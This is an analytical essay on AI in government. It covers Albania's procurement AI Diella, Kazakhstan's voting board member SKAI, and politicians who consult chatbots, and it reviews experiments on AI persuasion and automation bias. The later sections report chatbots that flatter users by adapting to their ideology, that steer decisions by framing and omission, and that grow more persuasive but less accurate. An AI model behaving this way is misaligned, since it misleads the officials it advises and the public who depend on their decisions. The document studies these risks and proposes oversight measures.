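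Albania achieved these figures before it used an AI system in its tenders, so they are evidence for ordinary reforms, such as publishing notices and changing the law. An AI system like Diella might add to these reforms, but Rama's own numbers suggest that the reforms matter more.

### Who is responsible for an award

The decree makes Rama politically responsible for the virtual ministry, but that does not settle who is legally responsible when the wrong company gets a contract. The government never named a person to answer for Diella's decisions, according to Vanguardia. The Democratic Party has taken the question to the Constitutional Court.

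A recent Albanian case shows how a human minister can be held responsible in ways that Diella cannot. About two months after Diella's appointment, prosecutors asked for the suspension of Belinda Balluku, then deputy prime minister, whom they accuse of breaking the rules on equal treatment in tenders. In February 2026 the Constitutional Court barred her from her duties. Rama criticised the ruling and opposed lifting her immunity, El País reported. Her case is separate from AKSHI's, and the accusation is not a conviction. But journalists can question her and a judge can punish her if the evidence supports it, whereas switching Diella off would punish nobody.

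The government now says that humans decide, which would mean the official who signs the award. This works well in a simple case. If the software gives bidder A 81 points and bidder B 74.5, and the official signs, he is responsible for having checked that the scores were right.

The official who has to approve the system's recommendation might have 40 pages of marks and an afternoon to read them. If he accepts the recommendation and it turns out to be corrupt, he can say that he trusted the system. If he rejects it, he has to explain why he overruled a minister that has no relatives to favor. Most officials would sign, because people tend to defer to automated recommendations (automation bias) and because signing is safer for their careers. A junior official could then take the blame for a choice that someone else made months earlier.

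Dividing responsibility according to who controlled what would be fairer. The buying ministry should name the person who approved the specification, the ceiling and the weights, and publish the weights before any bids arrive. AKSHI should name whoever approved the model's instructions and keep the version it used. The official who signs should answer for the final comparison and have the time and authority to reject it. Rama would remain answerable for putting the system there.

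The same records would make checking by hand useful. Any losing company can recalculate 81 and 74.5 in a minute, and will almost always find them correct. To find out whether the tender was fair, it also needs to know who chose 70 percent, when, and whether they had already seen the bids. Then it needs an appeals body that it can afford to use and that nobody can intimidate. The entrepreneur in the AKSHI case had already appealed, and prosecutors suspect that this was why he was kidnapped.

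## Kazakhstan's SKAI: an AI system with a vote on a state fund's board

SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) is an AI system that has held a voting seat on the board of Kazakhstan's national wealth fund since autumn 2025. Unlike Albania's Diella, SKAI votes on the same items as the human members.

The fund, Samruk-Kazyna, is a state holding company with $96 billion in assets, according to *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026). Its companies include the national railway and a telecoms operator. The government is the only shareholder and elects the board, which Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov chairs.

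Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, a chapter of its annual report, dates SKAI's election to 26 September 2025. The fund presented SKAI to President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev on 2 October as a "digital independent member", and SKAI took part in its first meeting later that month. An independent director normally has no job at the company or business ties to it, and so can judge management from outside. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, part of its sustainability report, reports four independent directors, all human, and identifies SKAI only as a "member".

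### What SKAI runs on and what it reads

SKAI uses Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model, and runs on Al-Farabium, a supercomputer developed by Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies. Ablaikhan Ospanov, the fund's managing director for digitalisation, told a government briefing in January 2026 that SKAI has no access to the open internet and that the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence owns the model, according to BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"*.

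According to Samruk-Kazyna's announcement, *First in the Region* (2025), SKAI analyses internal and external regulations, the board's decisions since 2008 and other material the fund has accumulated since its foundation. The fund's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* adds information on the whole investment portfolio to that list. Neither document lists the papers for a particular meeting, but SKAI presumably gets them, because it has to give an opinion on each agenda item.

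Ospanov said that SKAI writes a conclusion on every agenda item, then votes based on it. He did not explain what instructions the model receives, how it weighs profit against the government's other aims for the fund, or whether the human members read its conclusion before they vote. The instructions matter most, because whoever writes them sets SKAI's criteria for a good decision.

### Six meetings, almost all votes in favour

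By the time of the briefing, SKAI had taken part in six board meetings with three to seven items each, so it had voted on 18 to 42 items. Ospanov said it had voted in favour of practically all of them, "like the other members".

The annual report confirms the six meetings and shows that SKAI missed a seventh. A note attributes members' absences to "objective reasons", but it is unclear what that means for a computer program. Taking part in a meeting may also have meant only casting a vote, since the board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 by absentee voting, in which members vote without meeting.

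We can't judge the quality of SKAI's analysis from its votes alone, because a program that always voted "yes" would have had almost the same record. Boards often agree because committees have already examined the proposals, and weak ones may never reach a vote. Some of the fund's items were also routine, such as approving the annual report and the next year's work plan. To judge the analysis, someone outside the fund would have to read SKAI's written conclusions, especially on any item where it disagreed.

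### Condorcet's jury theorem

One mathematical argument for adding a member to a board is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. It covers a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct. If every member is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote among three members, or any larger odd number, is right more often than a single member. As the group grows, its chance of being right approaches 100 percent. If members are right less than half the time, a bigger group does worse.

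Suppose three independent members are each right 70 percent of the time. The majority is right in two cases:

- All three are right: 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343.
- Exactly two are right, which can happen in three ways: 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441.

Together these give 78.4 percent, so three fairly good judges make one better judge.

If the third member always copies the first, their two votes form a majority and the first member decides every outcome. The group is then right 70 percent of the time, the same as one person. If the third member copies the first only half the time and otherwise judges independently, the group is right 74.2 percent of the time.

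The copier is still right 70 percent of the time in all these cases. A fund that tested only its AI member's accuracy could not tell a useful member from one that copies, so it would also need to check whether the AI makes different mistakes from the other members.

### When SKAI's vote would count

A vote is pivotal if the outcome would have been different without it. When SKAI joined, the board had six human members and decided by simple majority. If all six voted, SKAI's vote could be pivotal only when they split three to three.

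If the six humans voted independently and each was right 70 percent of the time, they would split evenly on about 18.5 percent of items. The table shows what different versions of SKAI would add.

| How the board settles a three–three split | Chance that the board is right |
|---|---|
| No SKAI; a coin toss decides | 83.7% |
| SKAI decides, judging independently and right 70% of the time | 87.4% |
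| SKAI decides, but always copies one particular human | 83.7% |

An independent SKAI would make the board almost four percentage points more likely to decide correctly. If it copied one member instead, it would break ties no better than a coin toss, because when the board splits evenly, that member is as likely to be wrong as right. Copying would also give that member a second vote whenever the board was divided.

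The government elected a seventh human member in December 2025, so the board now has eight votes and a proposal needs five to pass. If a tie counts as a rejection and everyone votes, a "yes" from SKAI can never change the result. A proposal that the humans favour by four to three would have passed without SKAI, and one that they oppose by four to three only reaches a tie with SKAI's support. SKAI could change a result only by voting "no" when the humans favour a proposal by four to three, which would produce a tie, and it has hardly ever voted "no". If the prime minister, as chair, had a casting vote, SKAI's "yes" could also matter when the humans oppose a proposal by four to three, because it would create a tie that the prime minister could break in the proposal's favour.

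Almost every item has passed by a wide margin, so SKAI's vote has probably changed no outcomes so far. Its written opinion could have more influence, since a good argument can persuade several members before they vote. But an adviser without a vote could give the same opinion, and the fund has not explained what the vote adds.

### Management's papers and a ministry's model

A board supervises management, yet it gets most of its information from management. Suppose one proposal in ten comes with a forecast so misleading that it fools everyone who relies on it. If all the members rely on these forecasts, the board can't be right more than 90 percent of the time, however many members it adds. Condorcet's theorem doesn't apply here because the members' errors have a common cause.

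Human directors have some ways around this, such as telephoning an engineer, visiting a site or noticing that the finance director has avoided a question. Two of the fund's independent directors have run large companies abroad and can compare a forecast with their own experience. SKAI has no open internet access, which protects confidential papers and keeps out text that someone might plant on a website, but also prevents it from looking for outside evidence. A manager might be able to win its support without prompt injection, simply by leaving an unfavourable estimate out of the file.

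The fund's wider plans could make the problem worse. It uses the name SKAI for a family of tools, and it intends to combine assistants for procurement, finance, investment and risk in a single system. Within two years, it wants AI to support up to 70 percent of decisions across its companies. One assistant could then help write a proposal that the board's SKAI later assesses, and if both used the same model, they might miss the same flaws.

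SKAI's one real advantage is its access to old decisions. The longest-serving human director joined in July 2020, and SKAI can search records going back 12 years before that. It could point out that a project has already missed three deadlines, or that the board rejected a similar purchase in 2014. Past decisions are a less reliable guide to what the board should do now, especially if SKAI treats earlier approvals as a reason to approve something similar.

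The fund could also give SKAI information that management has not summarised. Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025* describes a pilot called SKAI Data, which collects production figures from several of the fund's companies in near real time. If the board's SKAI could compare those figures with management's papers, it might catch errors that a busy director would miss. This would be only a partial check, because the companies would still supply the figures.

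Another problem is that SKAI's model belongs to the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence, part of the same government that owns the fund, elects its board and provides its chairman. Changing the model or its instructions could make SKAI more favourable to a project the government wants. There is no evidence that anyone has done this, and the government has little need to, because it can already replace board members. The greater danger is that investors and citizens will mistake SKAI's vote for an outside opinion when the government controls it.

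Kazakhtelecom, which developed the supercomputer, has an interest in some board decisions. The fund requires members to declare conflicts of interest and not to vote on those matters. By that standard, SKAI should probably not vote on decisions about Kazakhtelecom, but a person would have to recognise the conflict and declare it.

Some of these doubts would be easy to test. The corporate secretary could record SKAI's opinion before any human member votes, then publish it once the matter is no longer confidential. Testers could also give SKAI two versions of the same proposal, one with a sound forecast and one with costs that plainly exceed the benefits. If SKAI approved both, its vote would not be a useful check on management.

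### Why the regulator objected

Kazakhstan's association of minority shareholders, QAMS, asked the country's financial regulator whether an AI system could be a director. The regulator said it could not, according to the reply that QAMS published and the Russian news agency TASS reported on 15 January 2026.

The regulator relied on Article 54 of the law on joint-stock companies, which allows only a natural person, meaning a human being, to sit on a board. It added that the rule is mandatory and applies to every joint-stock company, whoever owns it, so an exception for a state fund seems unlikely. The fund's own sustainability report cites the same law as a basis for choosing its directors.

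Legal personhood alone would not allow SKAI to be a director, because Kazakhstan requires directors to be natural persons. A company is a legal person and can own property, sign contracts and be sued, but it still can't be a director. Parliament would also have to change the rule for directors.

The regulator also said, going beyond the wording of Article 54, that an independent director is supposed to have professional judgement, personal responsibility and fiduciary responsibility (an obligation to act in the company's interest instead of one's own), and to be free of conflicts of interest. A director who approves a purchase from her brother's firm may have to pay for the loss herself and can lose her reputation and career, while SKAI has no money or career to lose.

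SKAI has no family to favor, so it has less need than a human director of a duty that restrains self-interest. But its owner and operators have interests, and the duty would not bind them merely because their system had a seat. Relying on the human directors' liability for the board's decisions works when they have examined the proposal themselves. It works badly when SKAI breaks a tie, because half of the human directors opposed the decision and nobody can sue SKAI.

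A person could instead accept liability for every vote that SKAI casts, but no sensible person would do so without the power to overrule it. Anyone with that power would be the real director, with SKAI as an adviser.

The legal objection may have had little practical effect so far. If a court declared SKAI's votes void, a unanimous decision would still have enough votes. However, a decision that passed only because of SKAI's vote would be easy to challenge.

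QAMS concluded that the appointment carried serious risks and could reduce investors' confidence. It had also asked the Prosecutor General's office for a legal assessment, but no reply is publicly known.

### After the regulator's answer

The fund didn't remove SKAI when the regulator's answer became public. In early May 2026, its website still listed SKAI alongside seven people, and the stock exchange announced a board of "eight people" (KASE, *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed*, 2026), which is correct only if SKAI is counted.

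In November the Anti-Corruption Service detained Nurlan Zhakupov, the fund's chief executive, on suspicion of corruption, and a court authorised his arrest, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan Temir Zholy gets new chairman* (2026). Zhakupov had introduced SKAI as a "quantum leap" in which people and technology would start making decisions together. He was also a member of the board and reported to it on the fund's results. The allegations remain unproven, and they don't show that SKAI failed, because a corrupt deal may never reach the board or may have paperwork that looks normal.

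The government appointed Zhenis Kassymbek, a former mayor of Astana, to replace him on 1 December 2026. At a meeting that day, Tokayev criticised ineffective boards of directors and said that the fund had become associated with bureaucracy, inefficiency and corruption. He ordered the government to prepare reforms within a month and to review the performance of the fund's management by the end of March 2027. SKAI's knowledge of past decisions therefore has drawbacks as well as benefits, because many of those decisions came from the system that the president now wants to change.

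Tokayev still wants the fund to lead in adopting new technology, but he said AI should not become a "toy", according to Qazinform's *Kazakh President orders Government to review Samruk-Kazyna management by March 2027*. It is unclear whether SKAI still has its seat, because the latest firm evidence dates from May 2026, before the change of leadership.

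## Sweden's prime minister: elected officials who consult chatbots

In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said that he often asked ChatGPT and other chatbots for a second opinion. Unlike Kazakhstan's SKAI, which casts a vote that can be counted, these chatbots have no formal role, so nobody else can tell whether a chatbot affected his decisions, and he may not know either.

Danh (2025), in *AI in government?*, quotes two questions Kristersson gave as examples to the business newspaper Dagens Industri: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" The Guardian's *'We didn't vote for ChatGPT'* (2025) reports that one newspaper accused him of falling for "the oligarchs' AI psychosis". The Guardian's headline quotes Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, who warned that relying on chatbots for simple things can make people overconfident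 in them. According to UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*, Kristersson's spokesperson replied that no sensitive information went into the tools.

That reply addresses what the prime minister typed into the chatbot, but Dignum was worried about the answers he got back. There is no evidence that a chatbot's answer changed any Swedish policy, but such evidence would be hard to find because government papers don't record this kind of second opinion. Kristersson did disclose his chatbot use voluntarily, and he remained accountable to voters for his decisions.

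### Britain's released records and the Emirates' advisory seat

Two other governments have arrangements that leave more of a record of officials' chatbot use. In Britain, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had said publicly that he used ChatGPT in his job, and early in 2025 the magazine New Scientist requested the records under freedom of information law. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) shows that the department refused a request for the full history in February. The magazine's first request failed because the history mixed personal and official conversations, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *FOI act could cover use of AI tools* (2025). New Scientist then asked for only the official conversations and received them in March.

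Kyle had asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts would reach the most people, and what terms such as "quantum" and "digital inclusion" meant, according to The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice*. The New World's *Will this stop politicians from using AI?* explains that a minister's search history stays private in Britain because a search doesn't produce new information. A chatbot writes an answer that did not exist before, so Kyle's records could be released. New Scientist calls the release a precedent for holding governments to account. A month after the story, the Scottish Government (2025) said it had not sent ministers or officials any guidance about ChatGPT in response.

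In June 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that from January 2026 a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet, of a ministerial council below it and of the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. The system would support decisions and analyse them in real time, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*. Middle East AI News' *AI advisors for all UAE government* reports that the announcement followed trials with the cabinet.

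In 2026 the government renamed the ministerial council the AI and Development Council. The council reviews draft laws and policies for the cabinet and supervises plans to expand the use of AI across the federal government, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council to AI and Development Council*. If the system is still a member, it now advises the body that oversees how widely the government uses AI.

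Ministers in Abu Dhabi know when advice comes from software and can argue with it, whereas Kristersson's colleagues might mistake a chatbot's idea for the prime minister's own. But the Emirati cabinet meets in private, so the public doesn't learn what the software advised, and the cabinet answers to the country's rulers, not to voters. In Britain, outsiders can eventually read a minister's exchange with a chatbot, but the minister's colleagues may not know about it when they decide. A government could both tell ministers when advice comes from software and let the public read that advice later.

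### How common it has become

By 2026, politicians in many parliaments were visibly using AI, mostly for speeches. The Economist's *AI-written speeches are taking over politics* estimates that AI drafted one in ten words spoken in British parliamentary debates, up from almost none in 2024. CityNews' *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (2026) reports that the magazine put the share in Canada's House of Commons as high as 20 percent in late 2025. Qazinform's *AI in parliament?* reports that journalists in the Netherlands found that 68 of 150 MPs had delivered speeches with AI-generated text.

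All three figures come from Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Its maker claims one false alarm in 24,000, and it flags very few speeches from before ChatGPT existed, so the totals are probably about right. But they measure drafting, which is a poor indicator of how much politicians rely on AI for advice. The Dutch MPs said they mainly used AI to shorten texts, improve sentences or refine arguments, which could leave their positions unchanged. A minister who asks a chatbot for the best objections to a bill, changes her mind and writes her own speech would not appear in the figures.

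Few politicians disclose that they use AI. Holyrood's *AI use is on the up by MPs* (2026) describes an analysis of about 4,200 motions in the UK Parliament in which none of the MPs whose texts showed signs of AI had disclosed using it.

American lawmakers have been more open about using chatbots for advice. Senator Tommy Tuberville asks ChatGPT about public health insurance while driving across Alabama, and says you can't know whether the answers are fully correct but "they put you on the right path", according to The New Republic's *Tommy Tuberville Brags He Talks to ChatGPT*. Representative Mike Flood asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying family homes while he worked on a housing bill. House rules let staff draft a bill with AI, but people must do the final review, and nobody may give a chatbot constituents' personal information. Most of the staff who spoke to the Washington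 Post didn't know the rules. One amendment to a defence bill reached the public with the words "Claude responded:" still in its summary.

Some lawmakers who consult chatbots have very little other help. Kent Roe sits in South Dakota's House of Representatives for up to 40 days a year, on top of a full-time job as a farmland appraiser. About 60 people do the research and drafting for the whole legislature, according to The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is creeping into American lawmaking* (2026). If Roe didn't ask a chatbot, he might well have to rely on a lobbyist's fact sheet.

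### How advice steers without an order

Suppose a justice minister asks a chatbot what other countries have done about teenagers who join gangs. It lists longer sentences, a lower age of criminal responsibility, curfews and electronic tags, and describes each one accurately. The minister freely picks the tags, but the chatbot has set part of the goal by listing only punishments. She never considers paying for youth workers or moving families away from a gang's territory.

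UW News' *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* (2025) reports that explicitly biased chatbots often tried to persuade people by changing how they framed a topic.

An answer can also mislead by leaving something out. If the chatbot says that youth crime fell after one country introduced tags, but omits that it had already been falling for six years, the minister draws the wrong conclusion even though every word is true. *LLMs are metaphor machines* argues that omission can be the biggest problem with AI summaries, and cites a 2024 report to an Australian parliamentary committee that found them significantly less accurate than human ones. Models have improved since then, but readers have not become better at noticing what is missing.

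A third danger is that the chatbot agrees too readily. If the minister writes "I'm thinking of using electronic tags, what do you think?", a model trained to please may give her reasons to do it. *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, a study of Brazilian politics, describes models that adapt to the user's ideology. Kristersson sensibly guards against this by asking whether he should think "the complete opposite", which invites disagreement. This doesn't help much when the list of options is too narrow, though, because the opposite of tagging teenagers is not tagging them, which doesn't add any other policy to the list.

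There is evidence that the fear of flattery is exaggerated. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that in a randomised experiment with 1,968 people, GPT-4 could make participants less sure of their views but not more sure. A leader who already agrees with the chatbot may have little certainty left to gain, but people ask for a second opinion when they are hesitating, and a hesitant leader could be swayed more.

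Even if a model has only a tiny effect on one office, its effect could be larger across many offices that all use it. Suppose that each of the 349 members of Sweden's parliament is undecided on a vote and equally likely to vote yes or no. Each then consults an adviser, whose advice makes a yes vote five percentage points more or less likely.

| Where the advice comes from | Expected yes votes | Chance of a majority for yes |
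|---|---|---|
| 349 separate advisers, whose slants point in random directions | 174.5 | 50% |
| One model, which slants every member towards yes | 192 | 97% |

Real members mostly vote with their parties, so no chatbot will swing the Riksdag like this. The arithmetic applies better to hundreds of small decisions by officials who don't consult each other. Nobody would notice a five-point slant, because a member would need about 400 of her own close votes to detect it.

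Offices do seem to favour the same product. ChatGPT received 88 percent of the spending ($100,580 of $113,740) in a year of US House of Representatives records that named an AI vendor, according to Gizmodo's *What Is Congress’s Favorite AI Tool?*. The count omits the Senate, free accounts and tools bundled with other software, so ChatGPT's true share may be lower. For example, the House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025. Licences also don't show how often anyone followed a chatbot's advice.

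### What the experiments tested, and on whom

Nobody has run a controlled experiment on prime ministers. Most of the evidence comes from members of the public.

| What people did | Who they were | Serving officials? |
|---|---|---|
| Talked to a chatbot with instructions to persuade them (2025) | 76,977 adults in the UK | No |
| Talked to a chatbot or a skilled human persuader (2026) | 6,923 people | No |
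| Wrote about social issues with a slanted writing assistant (2026) | 2,582 people | No |
| Received advice from an AI system that was sometimes wrong (2026) | 1,592 members of the US public and about 510 West Point cadets | No, though the cadets are training to be army officers |
| Judged a case after seeing a prediction that conflicted with other evidence | 1,345 civil servants, after two studies of other people | Yes |

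The largest of these, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later appeared in *Science*. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about nine minutes. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to a control group. When the instructions stressed facts and evidence, the effect rose to 10.6 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

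The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. The researchers regarded the two as the same size and attributed the gap to the developer's later training. A government office that used "GPT-4o" throughout that period would have ended up with a noticeably more persuasive model without deciding to change models.

The second large study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could earn bonuses, but AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. AI's advantage seems to come from making more claims. An ordinary AI conversation contained about 37 checkable claims, more than a minister would check between two meetings. When the researchers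 limited the AI to human speed and message length, the number fell to about 12 and its lead over specially coached debaters disappeared. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversation, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. This is reassuring about elections, where months may pass between an argument and a vote, but less so about government, because a minister can sign a decision while she still believes the argument.

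All those models had instructions to persuade, but nobody gave ChatGPT such instructions for Kristersson. The experiment in Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) is closer to his habits, because ordinary chatbot summaries of historical events shifted readers' social and political opinions. Dolan (2026) reports in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* that this shift can happen even when the facts are right.

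Officials and their staff also write with these tools. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with a slanted assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph supporting the assistant's position in a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. The 2026 experiments extended this to issues such as the death penalty and standardised tests. People's own attitudes moved towards the assistant's position (beSpacific, *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*, 2026) by nearly half a point on a five-point scale (PsyPost, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor telling them afterwards reduced the shift.

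The evidence on automation bias is more reassuring, and it includes the only serving officials in the table. *Human-AI interactions in public sector decision making* showed some participants a prediction from an algorithm and others the same kind of prediction from a human expert, along with evidence that contradicted it. The civil servants did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert. However, this comparison would not detect a problem if they followed bad advice from both equally often. They also took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes, so they had unusually good reason to be careful.

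In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for the public. Training may help, although cadets differ from the public in many other ways. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they liked AI. A busy prime minister who is enthusiastic about AI might be prone to the same error, but nobody has tested this.

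These results make it likely that chatbots sometimes shift what officials think, but they can't show by how much. The effect could be smaller for officials than for the average participant, because officials know more about their subjects and face consequences for their decisions. In the 2026 experiments, AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among better-informed people (5.4 points, against 7.0). But the effect could also be larger, because officials consult chatbots many times, and on questions where they haven't yet made up their minds.

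### Leaders have always had advisers

The obvious defence of Kristersson is that every leader takes some advice from people who want something, including party strategists, donors, trade unions, consultants and old friends. ChatGPT can't benefit from a political appointment. It can also give a quick answer at midnight, argue either side and answer a stupid question without impatience, which many ministers' staff don't do.

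The defence is right that chatbots should be compared with real advisers, faults included. One difference is that governments have built up rules for human advisers over a long time. Many advisers have to declare their financial interests. British ministers publish lists of their meetings with outside organisations, so a meeting with OpenAI's chief executive would be public. A question that a minister typed into OpenAI's chatbot would become public only through a successful freedom of information request.

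Kyle's question shows why that matters. He asked ChatGPT, an OpenAI product, why more small businesses weren't adopting AI. A human adviser from OpenAI could have answered honestly too, but Kyle would have known to discount the answer a little. There is no sign that ChatGPT's reply was slanted in OpenAI's favour, but even an unslanted reply could serve the company's interests because Kyle had already assumed that firms ought to adopt AI faster.

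The companies that supply chatbots have a lot at stake in legislation. OpenAI spent $1 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, and Anthropic nearly $1.6 million, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI also helped run ChatGPT training for senior congressional staff. Companies are entitled to lobby and to train their customers, but a legislator may talk to a company's lobbyist and consult its chatbot about the same bill, and only the conversation with the lobbyist counts as lobbying.

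The lack of minutes is a weaker complaint than it first appears, because a chatbot can keep every word of the question and the answer, while a chat with a donor over dinner leaves no record. However, the chatbot's record usually sits on a company's servers in an account the minister controls, and he can delete it.

A popular model can mislead more people than a human adviser can, and a declaration of interests would not fix that. An adviser with odd views about gangs misleads one justice minister, and a large consultancy can already mislead a dozen governments. A popular model can give the same narrow list of options to ministers, opposition MPs, journalists and the civil servants who are supposed to check the minister's idea, and they may take their agreement as confirmation. A committee also cannot call the model as a witness. It could call the supplier, who may not be able to explain why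 the model listed four punishments but left out youth workers.

### What would help

The easiest remedy is a separate account for official questions, with every conversation recorded automatically. Kyle's first defence was that his history mixed private and official conversations, and separate accounts would remove that problem. An auditor with a record of the exact question and the model version could also put the same question to three other systems and see which options the minister never saw.

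However, if every recorded question becomes a headline, ministers will stop asking or will use a private phone. Newspapers mocked a technology secretary for asking what "quantum" meant, but asking was better than pretending to understand a briefing. Releasing the records only after the decision, with exceptions for national security, would help. No rule will catch a minister who is determined to hide what she asks a chatbot, or what she asks people over dinner.

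*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that people changed their views less if they knew that a chatbot was meant to persuade them. In one version of the experiment, they could read its instructions. Yet warnings failed in the experiments with writing assistants. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that telling people a chatbot has been instructed to promote a flat tax is more useful than telling them that AI may be biased. Disclosure mostly helps with deliberate steering, because a company that doesn't intend to persuade anyone has no such intention to disclose.

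Disclosure to colleagues and voters serves a different purpose, since it shows them where an idea came from. If every document prepared with AI had to carry a label, nearly all documents would soon have one, and people would ignore it. It would be more useful for a briefing to state when a model supplied the options or evidence, and to include the question the model was asked. An official who only used AI to shorten a paragraph needn't say so. The public seems likely to accept this distinction. According to *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?*, people in the UK and Japan are open to MPs using AI as a tool but strongly resist handing democratic decisions to it.

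Eric Petry of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, thinks legislators and their staff should have hands-on experience with a range of AI products. Using two or three models would reduce the effect of one company's slant and show staff how much answers vary. It would not help where the models share a mistake, and it would let an official choose the answer she likes best. An office should therefore keep all the answers, including the ones it ignored.

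Under procurement rules, a government that buys thousands of licences could demand notice before the supplier changes the model, ownership of the records and the right to test the system. Such terms would at least have revealed the switch between the two versions of GPT-4o, but they don't cover a prime minister who uses an ordinary consumer account. Procurement rules can also be politically biased. Donald Trump's executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" tells agencies to buy models that meet its standard of neutrality, so the government that will take the advice also decides what counts as neutral. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* discusses the order as a sign that AI is becoming a partisan issue. A published test that an independent body designs and opposition parties can inspect would be safer than relying on the word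 of the supplier or the president.

Kristersson described what he was getting as a second opinion, which is accurate only if he had already formed his own. Without any law or contract, an official could also make a habit of writing two lines on what she intends to do and why before opening the chatbot, and her office could keep them with the answer. She and anyone who later read the file could then see if her decisions kept moving towards the model's suggestions.
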